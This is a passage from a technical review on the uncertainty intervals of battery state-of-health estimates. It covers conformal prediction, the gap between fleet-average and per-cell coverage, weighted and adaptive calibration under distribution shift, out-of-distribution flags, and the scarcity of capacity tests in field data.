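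High stated probabilities need large calibration sets. With the same 99 errors, a 99% interval uses the largest error, so one bad measurement can set the width for every battery. With n errors, the rule gives no finite interval for probabilities above n / (n + 1). In their simulated study, Filgueira da Silva and colleagues set aside ten cells from each of three batches to calibrate 90% intervals. If each cell counts as one independent case, 30 cells can support a stated probability of at most 96.8%.

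The basic rule gives every battery an interval of the same width, whether the battery is new or worn out. Conformalised quantile regression avoids this by correcting the limits from quantile regression. Developers score each calibration measurement by how far the true value lies outside the limits, or use a negative score if it lies inside. If the limits are 84 and 88%, a true value of 89% scores 1 and a true value of 86% scores −2. They then sort the scores, pick one by the same rule and move both limits outward by that amount, or inward if the score is negative.

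### Coverage, width and the calibration curve

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals, and width is the average distance between the limits:

coverage = (number of true values inside their intervals) / N

width = (1/N) Σ (upper limitᵢ − lower limitᵢ)

Intervals are calibrated if their coverage matches the stated probability. Coverage alone is easy to achieve, even without measuring any battery. If the SOH values in a test are spread evenly from 80 to 100%, a model that returns 81 to 99% for every battery has exactly 90% coverage. Its intervals are 18 points wide because they use no information about the individual battery.

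Comparing interval widths can also reverse a judgment based on coverage. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) reports coverage and width for intervals with a stated probability of 90%, averaged over 50 runs. The first width in the table is calculated from the size of the conformal correction.

| Method | Coverage | Width (megapascals) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 76.5% | 157 |
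| Quantile regression with conformal correction | 92.0% | 200 |
| Split conformal prediction | 91.8% | 98 |
| Gaussian process | 88.7% | 73 |

Uncorrected quantile regression had wide intervals that still missed almost a quarter of the true values, so the intervals must often have been wide in the wrong places. The conformal correction repaired the coverage, but the simpler conformal method reached the same coverage with intervals half as wide. For batteries, *From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises* (2026), which measures coverage for single cells as well as fleets, reports a Bayesian model with cautious coverage but intervals twice as wide.

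A calibration curve plots the coverage of a model's intervals at many stated probabilities. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. If the 50% intervals contain 49% of the true values but the 99% intervals contain only 94%, the curve is close to the diagonal in the middle and falls below it at the high end, so the model is overconfident at the level a safety case would use. Coverage is also hardest to measure there, because a correct 99% interval misses the true value only about once in 100 independent cases.

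### Accurate estimates with poor intervals

A model with a low average error can still give poor intervals. Roman and colleagues applied a correction step meant to make stated probabilities match observed ones, then calculated a coverage score at a stated probability of 90% for each of their four algorithms. The table gives averages over the test cells, with the root-mean-square percentage error in brackets.

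| Algorithm | CALCE and NASA cells | Fast-charged cells | Oxford cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian ridge regression | 89.2% (5.54%) | 91.7% (0.76%) | 68.1% (0.32%) |
| Gaussian process | 83.6% (4.51%) | 93.1% (1.91%) | 42.4% (0.65%) |
| Random forest | 54.7% (2.70%) | 79.7% (0.14%) | 72.6% (0.44%) |
| Neural-network ensemble | 86.3% (4.26%) | 91.0% (0.45%) | 91.2% (0.39%) |

The random forest was the most accurate algorithm on the first two groups but had the worst coverage on both. Its error on the fast-charged cells was 0.14%, but its intervals were so narrow that a fifth of the true values fell outside them. The neural-network ensemble was less accurate on those cells, but its coverage was much closer to 90%. Roman and colleagues recommend the ensemble for this reason and argue that a low error is not enough to justify use in the field. In the Oxford test, which included only four cells,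 two algorithms with errors below 0.7% had coverage of 68% and 42%.

The scores may not show how often cells were worse than a predicted lower limit, which is what a safety engineer needs to know. Roman and colleagues describe the scores as referring to a 90% confidence interval, but their formula counts the true values below the predicted 90% quantile. If they applied the formula as printed, a low score means that many cells were healthier than the upper limit. They separately report that all four algorithms overestimated capacity in 72 to 77% of cases on the Oxford cells.

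### An interval and a warning flag

In *Estimating the Battery State of Health with Quantified Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bogaert and de Pater (2026) use separate methods for uncertainty due to noise (aleatoric) and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge (epistemic). They randomly divided 46 of Severson's fast-charged cells into 32 for training, seven for validation and seven for testing. Their recurrent network estimates the capacity of a discharge from the voltage and current over the whole preceding charge.

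They estimated the noise with simultaneous quantile regression, a method from Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz. Ordinary quantile regression needs a separate model for each quantile, and the results can contradict each other, such as a 20% quantile of 1.7 Ah and a 30% quantile of 1.5 Ah. The simultaneous version draws a random quantile level τ for each training example in each round and gives it to the network as an extra input. After training, the same network can return any quantile, which makes contradictions less common. In Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz's own tests on eight datasets, the method's 95% intervals covered 92 to 95% of the true values.

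Bogaert and de Pater measured ignorance with orthonormal certificates, a method also from Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz. They replaced the last layer of the trained network with a new one that has 128 outputs, the certificates, and trained only this layer to make every output zero for every training charge. A penalty keeps the outputs different from one another, because otherwise the layer could return zero for everything. Outputs far from zero indicate that a new charge differs from the training charges. The score is the average of the squared outputs, and Bogaert and de Pater flag a charge as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, if its score exceeds that of 95% of the training charges. The score has no unit, so they cannot add it to an interval in ampere-hours, and the user gets the warning separately from the interval.

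On the seven test cells, the root-mean-square error was 0.00343 Ah (0.00323 Ah in the paper's conclusion), or about 0.3% of the rated 1.1 Ah. The pooled calibration curve was close to the diagonal, with slightly too much coverage at most levels. At the 99% level, coverage was too low, and capacity fell below the lower limit more often than the stated 1%.

Results for individual cells were less consistent. For battery 5, the intervals were very narrow and contained the true capacity. For battery 29, the network consistently overestimated capacity by a small amount, which is the unsafe direction, and the true value sometimes fell outside the equally narrow 98% interval. A pooled curve can therefore look good even when the model is persistently overconfident on one of the cells.

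Near the end of life, the network overestimated the capacity of every test cell. Charging normally takes less time as these cells age, because they hold less charge. In the last few cycles it takes longer, because the worn cell reaches its voltage limit early and the charger reduces the current. Bogaert and de Pater suggest that the network had learned to associate a short charge with low capacity. Only 1.5% of the training charges showed this late increase in charging time. The intervals did widen at this stage. The flag marked none of the charges in the first 90% of the test cells' lives and an average of 36% in the last 10%.

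Bogaert and de Pater conclude that the flag correctly identifies when not to trust the estimate. The figures support a weaker claim, because the flag did not appear for 64% of the charges in the last tenth of life, or during the earlier overestimates for battery 29.

In a second experiment, the network was trained on only the first 60% of each training cell's life, to imitate an operator who keeps batteries in service longer than the developers expected. For battery 5, the estimates stayed accurate well beyond the ages covered in training, then worsened after about 900 cycles. The intervals stayed narrow even as the estimates worsened, but the certificate score rose clearly. This is the study's best evidence for using both the intervals and the score, though it comes from one cell.

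### What a flag can detect

A certificate detects a broken relationship between features. Suppose two of the network's internal features, a and b, always satisfy b = 2a in the training data. A certificate that calculates 2a − b then returns zero for every training example. For a new charge with a = 4 and b = 11, it returns −3, which may trigger the flag. For a charge with a = 40 and b = 80, it would still return zero, even if those values were far outside the training range. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz show mathematically that certificates can separate familiar from unfamiliar data only if the two differ enough in directions where the training data hardly vary.

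A faulty sensor, a new charging method or an unusual late-life charge can therefore trigger a flag if it changes the features in such a direction. Flags based on distance, such as the variance of a Gaussian process, would also catch the charge with a = 40. But neither kind of flag can detect concept shift, in which familiar inputs come to correspond to a different SOH. Certificates also miss any difference that the network's earlier layers have removed, because they receive only the output of those layers.

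By definition, 5% of the training charges exceed the threshold, so the flag marks rare inputs as well as new ones. A flag rate of 36% in the last tenth of life and zero before that averages about 3.6% overall, which is below the 5% in training. A lower threshold would have flagged more of the poor late estimates but also raised more false alarms. The flag does not show the size or direction of the error, and a flagged estimate can be correct. When an estimate is flagged, Bogaert and de Pater propose that a person inspect the sensor data or that the operator plan with a larger margin.

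Developers need unfamiliar cases in the test set to check whether uncertainty rises where a model fails. Thelen and colleagues recommend that such cases make up at least 30% of the set. The coverage and width of the intervals do not show whether the widest ones belong to the worst estimates. Developers can check this by discarding the most uncertain estimates step by step and seeing whether the error of the rest falls.

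### Too little coverage and too much

When coverage is too low, batteries turn out worse than the lower limit more often than the operator expects. Lim and Wong (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Battery State of Health Estimation*, combine dropout or an ensemble with artificial noise added to the sensor readings to produce intervals with a stated probability of 95%. The abstract gives a coverage of 62.9%, while the results section gives 91.2%, both with an average width of 23.1% of the normalised SOH range. The results section also gives 89.8% on the Oxford cells. The intervals should miss five true values in 100, but they miss about 37 if the abstract is right and about nine if the results section is right.

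Both figures are hard to reconcile with the reported RMSE of 0.01175. Half the average width is 0.116, almost ten times the RMSE. At most about 1% of errors can be that large, so intervals of constant width centred on the estimates would have covered at least about 99% of the true values. Either the widths vary greatly or the width and the RMSE are on different scales.

Another problem is that the interval formula divides each variance by the number of runs, 50 in this case, which gives a confidence interval. Thelen and colleagues explain that a confidence interval estimates where an average lies and shrinks to nothing as the sample grows, whereas a prediction interval has to contain an individual value. More runs would therefore narrow Lim and Wong's interval without adding any information about the battery. If dropout and sensor noise each cause a standard deviation of one point, the formula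 gives an interval of ±0.4 points, while adding the variances without dividing gives ±2.8.

Intervals from recent generative models also contain the true value less often than they should. *FlowBatt* (Eivazi, Sharaawy and colleagues, 2026) generates up to 500 possible SOH curves for a cell from its first 20 or 100 cycles and uses the range of the middle 90% as the interval. Across five test sets, coverage was 70.2 to 88.4%, and the average width was only 0.4 to 1.7 points. On the set with the lowest coverage, raising the stated probability from 90 to 95% increased coverage only from 70.2 to 72.5%. When an interval misses the true value, the whole group of curves is probably too high or too low, so a slightly wider range does not help.

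Too much coverage wastes usable battery life. In *MARS*, Izabayo and Zhao (2026) predict the remaining life of four widely used NASA cells and four CALCE cells. They combine a neural network with a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate of the battery's internal state after each voltage reading. Their 95% intervals had 100% coverage on the NASA cells and 99.2% on the CALCE cells. The intervals averaged 162 cycles wide on the CALCE cells and 102 on the NASA cells, which last only about 150 cycles. The table compares several methods on the NASA cells.

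| Method | Coverage | Width (cycles) | Mean absolute error (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 100% | 101.8 | 3.3 |
| MARS without the Kalman filter | 91.7% | 16.6 | 2.8 |
| Physics-informed network | 95.8% | 12.2 | 2.5 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | 96.9% | 12.6 | 1.5 |
| Pair of transformers | 92.7% | 19.1 | 2.9 |

Two of the other methods came closer to 95% coverage than Izabayo and Zhao's, with intervals about an eighth as wide, although Izabayo and Zhao call their own intervals well calibrated. Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty in the Kalman filter's estimate of the battery's internal state, which accounts for 84 to 99% of the total variance on these cells. All the coverage figures in the table are multiples of 1/96, which suggests a test of 96 measurements. If so, only four measurements separate 95.8% from 100%. Izabayo and Zhao divided the data 3:1:1 between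 training, validation and testing. Four whole cells cannot be split in that ratio, so the test probably includes cells that the model was trained on.

On the CALCE cells, the intervals narrowed to three cycles over the last 30 cycles of life and still covered 98.7% of the true values, which would be precise enough to schedule a replacement. On the NASA cells, the intervals were still 40 cycles wide at that stage, which was more than the remaining life. Earlier in the NASA cells' life, they were about 140 cycles wide, or 70 on either side of the estimate, so an operator who retired each cell when the lower limit reached zero would discard it about halfway through its life.

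## Why a 90% interval can fail for one cell or after a change of conditions

Conformal prediction guarantees that 90% intervals will contain the true value at least 90% of the time, averaged over many batteries, if new batteries behave like those in the calibration set. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors. Ensembles, dropout and Gaussian processes have no such guarantee, and battery researchers have begun to add a conformal step to their forecasts. But an operator needs to know about one battery, often in conditions that the developers never tested.

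### What the guarantee promises

Let α be the accepted share of misses, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval, and let n be the number of calibration measurements. If those measurements and the new one are exchangeable, split conformal prediction ensures that

1 − α ≤ P(the true value lies inside the interval) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 99 measurements, the probability is at least 90% and less than 91%. The upper limit also requires that no two errors are equal. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) states both limits and works out what happens when exchangeability fails.

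Errors from batteries picked at random from one fleet, all used in the same way, are exchangeable because no order is more likely than another. If errors grow with age, a fleet's errors listed by date are not exchangeable, because the large ones tend to come last. So developers who calibrate intervals on a fleet's first three years and use them in the fourth lose the 90% guarantee.

The 90% probability is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. With 99 independent errors, the actual coverage on future batteries varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and with 30 errors, about 5 points. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows that split conformal prediction limits this variation without modification, but that exact coverage for each individual input is usually unattainable.

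The 90% probability is also an average over batteries. Suppose a fleet has 100 cells with equally many measurements each. Coverage is 90% if the intervals miss the true value for one measurement in ten on every cell, but also if they always contain it for 90 cells and never for the other ten. The guarantee allows both cases, so the intervals for a particular cell can be wrong every time.

The conformal rule alone can produce such a result. Suppose a model's errors are always 3 points on 8% of cells and spread evenly between 0 and 1 point on the rest. The 90th percentile of all errors is then 0.98 points, which becomes the half-width for every cell. Coverage is 98% on the cells with smaller errors, zero on the other 8%, and 90% overall.

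### Why no method can promise coverage for every cell

A stronger promise would be 90% coverage at every possible input x:

P(the true value lies inside the interval | inputs = x) ≥ 1 − α.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain why no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at each exact measurement without further assumptions. Suppose a method is calibrated on 1,000 charges and returns an SOH interval of 84 to 88% for a new charge with a constant-current phase of exactly 42 minutes. Suppose also that a second fleet is identical, except that cells whose constant-current phase is within a millisecond of 42 minutes have an SOH of 60%. A calibration sample from the second fleet would almost certainly include none of those cells, so the method would return the same interval and be wrong.

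To meet the 90% guarantee in every such fleet, the interval would have to include 60%, and each other possible value, at least nine times out of ten. Its average width would then be at least 90 points for an SOH between 0 and 100%, and infinite for a quantity with no upper or lower limit.

The second fleet is artificial, since SOH normally varies smoothly with charging time. If developers assume this smoothness, they can approach the stated coverage at each input as the data grow. The guarantee then depends on that assumption, which some real batteries violate. A cell with a hidden defect or an approaching knee can give the same readings as a healthy one.

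Promising coverage only for sizeable subgroups does not help much. An operator might want 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the fleet, without naming the subgroups in advance. Intervals with 99% average coverage achieve this, because even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most a tenth of it. For subgroups of one in a thousand, the average coverage has to be 99.99%, which requires at least 9,999 calibration cases. Barber and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary subgroups, no method can do substantially better than raising the average coverage in this way. Developers can do better if they limit the subgroups beforehand, for example to batteries with similar inputs.

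### Coverage cell by cell

Xiangyu Liu, an independent researcher, measured the difference between average and per-cell coverage in *From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises*. The study uses 100,501 cycles from Severson's 124 fast-charged cells. A linear model forecasts each cell's SOH one cycle ahead from seven simple features, including the last capacity, its recent slope and the last charging time. Split conformal prediction then adds a 90% interval. Liu tried three splits, all by whole cells:

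- a random split into 74 cells for training, 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, repeated five times;
- the official split of the dataset, with 20 cells for training, 21 for calibration and 83 for testing;
- a split by date, with 84 cells from 2017 for training and calibration and 40 from 2018, which had different charging protocols, for testing.

| Split | Coverage over all test cycles | Coverage on the worst cell | Cells with coverage below 85% |
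|---|---|---|---|
| Random (median of five) | 90.6% | 64.2% | 28% |
| Official | 87.5% | 1.4% | 35% |
| By date | 79.9% | 0.1% | Not reported |

In the random split, overall coverage matches the target, but coverage for more than a quarter of the cells is well below it. Chance explains little of this shortfall. Errors on successive cycles of a cell tend to be correlated, so 800 cycles might provide only as much information as 100 independent ones. Even with so few, chance alone would lower coverage for the worst of 25 cells only to about 84%.

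The 1.4% in the official split means the intervals contained the true value in two of 148 cycles. This is probably the cell that failed first, since 148 cycles is the shortest lifetime in the dataset, and so the one an operator would most have needed a warning about. In the split by date, the intervals for one cell contained the true value in only one of 835 cycles, and the overall coverage of 79.9% was also too low. When Liu mixed the batches and drew random splits of the same size, coverage was usually between 85 and 94%, so the shortfall comes from the difference between the batches.

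In the random split, the half-width of these intervals was only 0.19 points of SOH, less than the 0.5% difference that Hußenether and colleagues found between consecutive capacity tests. A true value can fall outside such a narrow interval and still be close enough for any practical decision, and coverage does not measure how far outside it falls. The results for longer horizons are therefore more relevant to safety. At 50 cycles ahead, the half-width was 1.18 points, and coverage on the worst cell was only 53.9%.

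Liu also applied the intervals to the eight Oxford cells, which have a different chemistry, shape and load. Coverage fell to 28.6% overall and 13.7% on the worst cell. Part of this fall occurred because the Oxford laboratory measured capacity only once every 100 drive cycles, so one step ahead covers far more ageing than it does in Severson's data. An interval of ±0.08 points, sized for a single cycle, could hardly contain the change. When Liu trained and calibrated on other Oxford cells instead, coverage rose to 93.3% overall but only to 68.6% on the worst cell. The gap between average and per-cell coverage therefore appears in more than one dataset.

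The study has a single author and uses one simple forecasting model, but Liu wrote down the pass criteria before the final runs, reported the ones that failed and published the code. Liu also cites similar evidence from other data. Gül (2026) studied how many capacity measurements conformal intervals for NASA, Oxford and CALCE cells need to stay valid when operating conditions change. With no measurements from the target cells, coverage fell from 90.3% to 22.1% after such a change.

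### How wide intervals can hide a shift

Filgueira da Silva and colleagues report the opposite result. They calibrated 90% intervals on simulated source cells and applied them to target cells with different currents and electrodes. Mean coverage on the target cells was 98.8%, and they conclude that conformal prediction "preserves its validity under domain shift".

The width of the intervals is enough to explain this result. The half-width was 2.04 points, which is 24 times the network's RMSE on source cells (0.085) and 2.6 times its RMSE on target cells (0.781). If errors on the target cells follow a normal distribution centred on zero, an interval of that width contains about 99% of the true values. An interval sized to contain 90% of the true values on source cells would have a half-width of about 0.14 points and would contain only about 14% of the true values on target cells. These percentages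 are calculated from the published RMSEs, assuming normally distributed errors, and are not results from Filgueira da Silva and colleagues.

The half-width of 2.04 points is also hard to reconcile with the source RMSE. If a tenth of the source test errors were larger than 0.27 points, their squares alone would push the RMSE above 0.085, so the 90th percentile of those errors cannot exceed 0.27, whatever their distribution. The errors on the calibration cells must therefore have been much larger than those on the source test cells, although both sets came from the same simulation settings. The paper does not say why, but one possible reason is that the calibration used the largest error over each cell's whole life.

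Whatever the cause, the intervals were wider than the source cells required, which kept coverage high when the errors grew ninefold on the target cells. A larger shift, or intervals that fitted the source errors more closely, would have removed that margin. Anyone who relies on high coverage after a shift should therefore compare the half-width with the RMSE in both domains.

### Giving relevant errors more weight

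If some calibration errors come from conditions closer to those of the new battery, developers can give them more weight. Barber and colleagues assign each calibration error sᵢ a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the new measurement a weight of 1. The half-width is the smallest t for which

(total weight of errors no larger than t) ≥ (1 − α) × (Σ wᵢ + 1).

Suppose a fleet has 100 old forecast errors, spread evenly from 0.01 to 1 point, and 20 recent ones from after a change of use, spread evenly from 0.1 to 2 points. If all errors have equal weight, the 90% interval has a half-width of 1.0 point, which covers only half of the recent errors. If each old error instead has a weight of 0.1, the total weight is 31 (10 for the old errors, 20 for the recent ones and 1 for the new forecast). The half-width must then cover errors with a combined weight of at least 0.9 × 31 = 27.9, so it rises to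 1.8 points and covers 18 of the 20 recent errors.

The weighted method also has a guarantee that does not require exchangeability:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (Σ wⱼ + 1).

Here dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the errors would change if calibration measurement i and the new measurement swapped places. It ranges from 0, if the swap makes no difference, to 1. In the example, recent errors have a distance of 0. If old errors have a distance of 1, guaranteed coverage is 90 − 32 = 58% with the weights and 7% without them. The bound is pessimistic, but it shows how giving irrelevant errors less weight limits the loss of coverage.

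Barber and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with two abrupt changes. Standard 90% intervals contained the true value 83.5% of the time, and weighted intervals did so 88.4% of the time. On Australian electricity data, coverage was 85.2% for standard intervals and 89.0% for weighted ones. When the researchers also refitted the forecasting model with more weight on recent data, coverage in the simulation reached 90.6% and the intervals were narrower than the standard ones.

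Nobody can measure the distances dᵢ before a battery's conditions change, so the formula can't be used to calculate the loss of coverage in advance. For a completely new distribution, as Barber and colleagues say, no method can guarantee coverage. Coverage also takes many measurements to recover. If weights shrink by 1% with each step into the past, the loss can still be up to 5 points after 300 measurements under the new conditions, which is six years of data for an operator who carries out 50 capacity tests a year. Because the loss is additive, it matters most for intervals with high nominal coverage. A two-point loss raises the miss rate of a 90% interval from 10% to 12%, but it raises that of a 99.9% interval from 0.1% to 2.1%, a 21-fold increase.

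An older version of the method, by Tibshirani and colleagues, weights each calibration measurement by the ratio of its inputs' frequency in the target domain to their frequency in the source domain. This can correct for covariate shift if developers know the ratio accurately. It does not help with concept shift, because it relies on the same inputs having the same distribution of SOH in both domains.

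Liu's weighted method for batteries gives more weight to calibration cells that behaved like the test cell at about cycle 23, belong to the same batch or are of a similar age. It also limits the influence of cells with long records. The table compares it with other methods on the random split. The third column gives the coverage that 90% of the cells exceed.

| Method | Overall coverage | Coverage exceeded by 90% of cells | Coverage on the worst cell | Half-width (points) |
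|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 90.6% | 75.0% | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Weighted conformal | 90.9% | 83.0% | 69.4% | 0.21 |
| Separate calibration for each batch | 89.9% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 0.22 |
| Gaussian process | 96.5% | 91.3% | 78.6% | 0.11 |
| Bayesian model with batch-level variances | 95.3% | 86.3% | 83.1% | 0.39 |

Weighting halved the shortfall from 90% coverage for the poorly covered cells but helped the worst cell only slightly. The Gaussian process did better on every measure. Liu attributes its high coverage to a fitting failure that inflated its uncertainty, but its intervals were the narrowest of all, so its forecasts were probably more accurate. Its advantage disappeared on the 2018 cells, where coverage was only 81.4% even though the interval half-width grew to 4.54 points.

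On those 2018 cells, Liu's weighting reduced coverage from 79.9% to 57.5%, and to 51.0% when the weights concentrated on the single most similar battery. Cells that resembled a 2018 cell early in life had much smaller forecast errors than that cell had later, so the interval became too narrow. These coverage figures are for capacity expressed as SOH. In ampere-hours, weighting lowered coverage only slightly, from 81.0% to 80.5%. Liu calls the 80.5% a mild improvement over 79.9%, but 79.9% is the unweighted figure for SOH.

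Choosing weights by similarity assumes that cells that look alike also have similar errors. In Liu's data, this assumption held within a group of protocols but failed between groups, and the inputs did not show which case applied.

### Updating the interval after each measurement

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval according to its recent record. After each forecast, the method checks whether the true value fell inside and changes the miss rate it aims for:

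α_next = α_now + γ × (α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the speed. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value they used, each miss lowers the aimed-for rate by 0.0045 and so widens the next interval. Each success raises it by 0.0005. Their tests on share prices included the 2008 financial crisis, when the coverage of fixed intervals fell far below 90% and that of the adaptive ones stayed close to it.

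The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. Over T forecasts that start from α,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (1 − α + γ) / (Tγ), for α below one half.

If all the forecasts are for one battery, the bound applies to that battery specifically, which neither standard nor weighted conformal prediction can offer. But it requires far more measurements than a battery yields. With γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/T, so 1,000 forecasts guarantee coverage of only 72%, and guaranteeing 89% takes 18,100. For a pack with 20 capacity tests in its life, the bound gives no guarantee. Raising γ to 0.1 guarantees 40% coverage for the same 20 tests, but the intervals then vary widely from one test to the next.

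The method also reacts late. It ultimately meets its coverage guarantee by making the interval infinitely wide, but from its initial setting this takes 23 misses in a row. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists four successors designed to address the slow adaptation that comes with a small γ. All four need the true value after each forecast. Share prices arrive daily, but an operator learns whether a forecast 200 cycles ahead was right only 200 cycles later, and only if someone measures the capacity. A cell that passes its knee in the meantime has already lost capacity that the interval should have accounted for.

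An operator could collect enough measurements by combining the tests from a whole fleet into one sequence. But the guarantee would then apply to the fleet's average again, and a few cells could still account for most of the misses.

### Calibrating for a group or for the cell itself

If developers know which groups of batteries behave differently, they can calibrate each group separately. The guarantee then holds within each group whose members are exchangeable. This requires more data, because every group needs at least nine independent calibration cases for a 90% interval and 99 for a 99% interval. Thirty cells divided evenly among six groups would give each group five, which is too few for either interval.

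How well separate calibration works also depends on how the cells are grouped. In Liu's random split, calibrating by batch raised the coverage of most of the poorly covered cells but left the worst cell at 63.1%, because that cell differs from the others in its batch. For the 2018 cells, the method had no calibration data from the new batch, so it used the 2017 errors for every forecast and gave the same result as the standard method.

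Capacity measurements from the target cell are more informative. Liu reports that in Gül's study, a warm-up period with such measurements restored coverage after the conditions changed. A few early measurements may not always be enough, since correcting each battery's average error removed only a small part of the total error in Le and Nguyen's data.

An interval based only on the cell's own errors would need nine capacity tests for a stated probability of 90%, which would take nine years at one test a year. By then the early errors may no longer represent the present ones, so the calibration errors and the new error may not be exchangeable. A more practical approach is to combine a few tests of the target cell with data from other cells. Su and colleagues found that early data from the target cells were enough for a median error of about 1%, but this does not show how often an interval would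 contain the true value.

### Why the number of batteries limits the evidence

Liu's calibration sets contain thousands of cycles, but this does not ensure that a 90% interval will be reliable for a new cell. A new cell's cycles resemble each other more than they resemble those in the calibration set. Shuffling all the cycles together would destroy this pattern, so cycles from different cells are not exchangeable. Whole cells can be exchangeable if they come from the same production and have the same kind of use.

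Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model's error is constant for each cell but differs between cells. A calibration set of 25 cells with 1,000 cycles each then contains 25,000 errors but only 25 different values. The usual rule picks the 22,501st smallest error, which comes from the cell with the 23rd smallest value. A new cell is equally likely to take any of 26 places in the ranking, so the probability that its error is no larger than the chosen one is 23/26, or 88.5%. With four calibration cells, the rule picks the largest error and the probability is 80%. Recording more cycles per cell would not change either probability.

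Real errors vary within a cell too, so a long record adds some information. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent measurements is

K × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

for K cells with m cycles each and a correlation of r between errors of the same cell. With 25 cells, 1,000 cycles and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 50. Doubling the number of cycles leaves it at 50, whereas doubling the number of cells raises it to 100.

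*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) extends conformal prediction to grouped data, such as repeated measurements from each of several cells. The method gives every group the same total weight, however many measurements it contains, and reserves an equal share for the new group. The paper also shows that even a few repeated measurements at the same inputs allow a stronger guarantee than average coverage. For intervals on new batteries, ageing many cells with occasional capacity tests is usually more useful than ageing a few cells with frequent tests.

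Liu's weighted method met this limit in two tests. The calibration set in the official split had about 20 cells, few of which resembled the 2018 cells. For 43 of the 83 test cells, no setting could give the method the equivalent of 20 equally weighted batteries. Weighting changed nothing within the Oxford data, where each test left only four cells for calibration. Liu concludes that a fleet owner should spend money on testing a wider variety of batteries before testing the same ones for longer. Testing thirty more cells from the same factory on the same charging schedule would reduce uncertainty about that schedule but add little information about any other.

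Pregowska and Marynowicz treated whole cells as the independent cases when they put 90% intervals around their predictions of battery lifetime. On charging protocols absent from training, coverage was 90.3% with five capacity records, 91.0% with ten and 95.5% (42 of 44 cells) with 20. Coverage can therefore stay above 90% when the protocol changes. But the intervals had to be wide to allow for large differences between cells, and the coverage figures are again averages over all the cells in the test.

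### Withholding an estimate

When too little of the calibration data is relevant to a battery, the software can withhold the interval and ask for a capacity test. Weighted conformal prediction has a built-in rule for when to withhold it. If the calibration weights add up to less than nine, no finite 90% interval satisfies the formula. In Liu's tests, the rule never took effect, even on the 2018 cells, where coverage fell to 57.5%. The weights of thousands of cycles easily add up to nine, although they may come from only a few relevant batteries. Liu suggests basing the rule on the equivalent number of batteries instead.

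A flag for unfamiliar inputs could also be a trigger. The one Bogaert and de Pater tested would have withheld about a third of the estimates in the last tenth of the test cells' lives, but such flags miss concept shift.

Withheld estimates can also inflate reported coverage if they are counted as infinitely wide intervals, which always contain the true value. For example, if a method withholds half of its estimates and its intervals contain the true value for 80% of the rest, its reported coverage is 90%. Developers should therefore report the share of withheld estimates separately, as Liu does, and calculate coverage only on the estimates that an operator would receive.

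Developers know before a planned change, such as a new charging protocol or cell supplier, that the old calibration errors may no longer apply. Liu proposes a requalification period in which cells age under the new conditions before they join the calibration set. These cells have to get near the end of life before they can support forecasts for that stage.

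## Accuracy of state-of-health figures in vehicles and storage systems in use

Checking a state-of-health estimate or recalibrating its uncertainty interval requires capacity measurements from batteries in use, and these are scarce. Hadzalic, Hamar and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-supervised battery state of health estimation for field applications*, describe operating data from about 55,000 BMW i3 electric cars, of which just over 3,000 had undergone a standardised capacity test. For most other batteries, researchers must infer the "true" capacity from ordinary operation. The reported field error is then the difference between two estimates, both of which may be wrong.

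### What changes outside the laboratory

Few drivers empty the battery before they recharge it. In data from 300 electric cars in China, which Zhao and Træholt (2026) analyse in *Quantifying the Gap Between Laboratory Battery Test Patterns and Field Duty Profiles*, the median charge started at 38% full and ended at 96%. The usual way to estimate capacity from such a charge is

capacity = charge added / change in state of charge.

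Suppose a pack rated at 155 Ah takes in 80 Ah while its displayed state of charge rises from 38% to 96%. Its capacity is then 80 / 0.58 = 138 Ah, and its SOH is 89%. But the displayed state of charge is an estimate, typically accurate to within two or three percentage points (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Battery health reporting fails independent validation across manufacturers*). If both readings are two points off in opposite directions, the true change is 54 or 62 points, and the SOH is 96% or 83%.

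The calculation can also be circular. Many BMSs track the state of charge partly by counting the charge that flows in and dividing it by a stored capacity. If the stored value is still 155 Ah, a charge of 80 Ah raises the displayed state of charge by 51.6 percentage points, and dividing 80 Ah by that rise gives 155 Ah again, however worn the pack is. Correcting the display requires an independent signal, such as the voltage after a long rest.

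Sensors in the field are coarser than those in a laboratory. In the cars that Park and colleagues studied, the recorded pack voltage changes in steps equivalent to 0.5 to 2.6 millivolts per cell. In *Estimating the Health and State of Charge of Each Cell*, Cornejo, Meyer-Schwickerath and colleagues (2026) used cell voltages logged every 10 seconds and temperatures logged every 15 seconds, with gaps. They also found that a change from 15 to 35 °C altered a cell's resistance by 50 to 60%, which was more than the difference between most cells, so the effect of cold can easily be mistaken for wear.

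Tests on single cells cannot show how one weak cell limits a pack. When cells are connected in series, the weakest reaches its voltage limit first, and discharge stops for the whole group. If eleven cells have an SOH of 75% and the twelfth has 38%, the average is 72%, but the group delivers only 38% of its original charge. An SOH calculated from the group's total voltage tends towards the average.

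Public field data still rarely include independent capacity tests. *Public Battery Field Data* (Masse, 2026) lists 37 datasets from batteries in use, 20 of them from 2025 and 2026, but only a few include such tests, for example annual full-power tests of a grid battery.

### The displayed state of health of 1,114 electric cars

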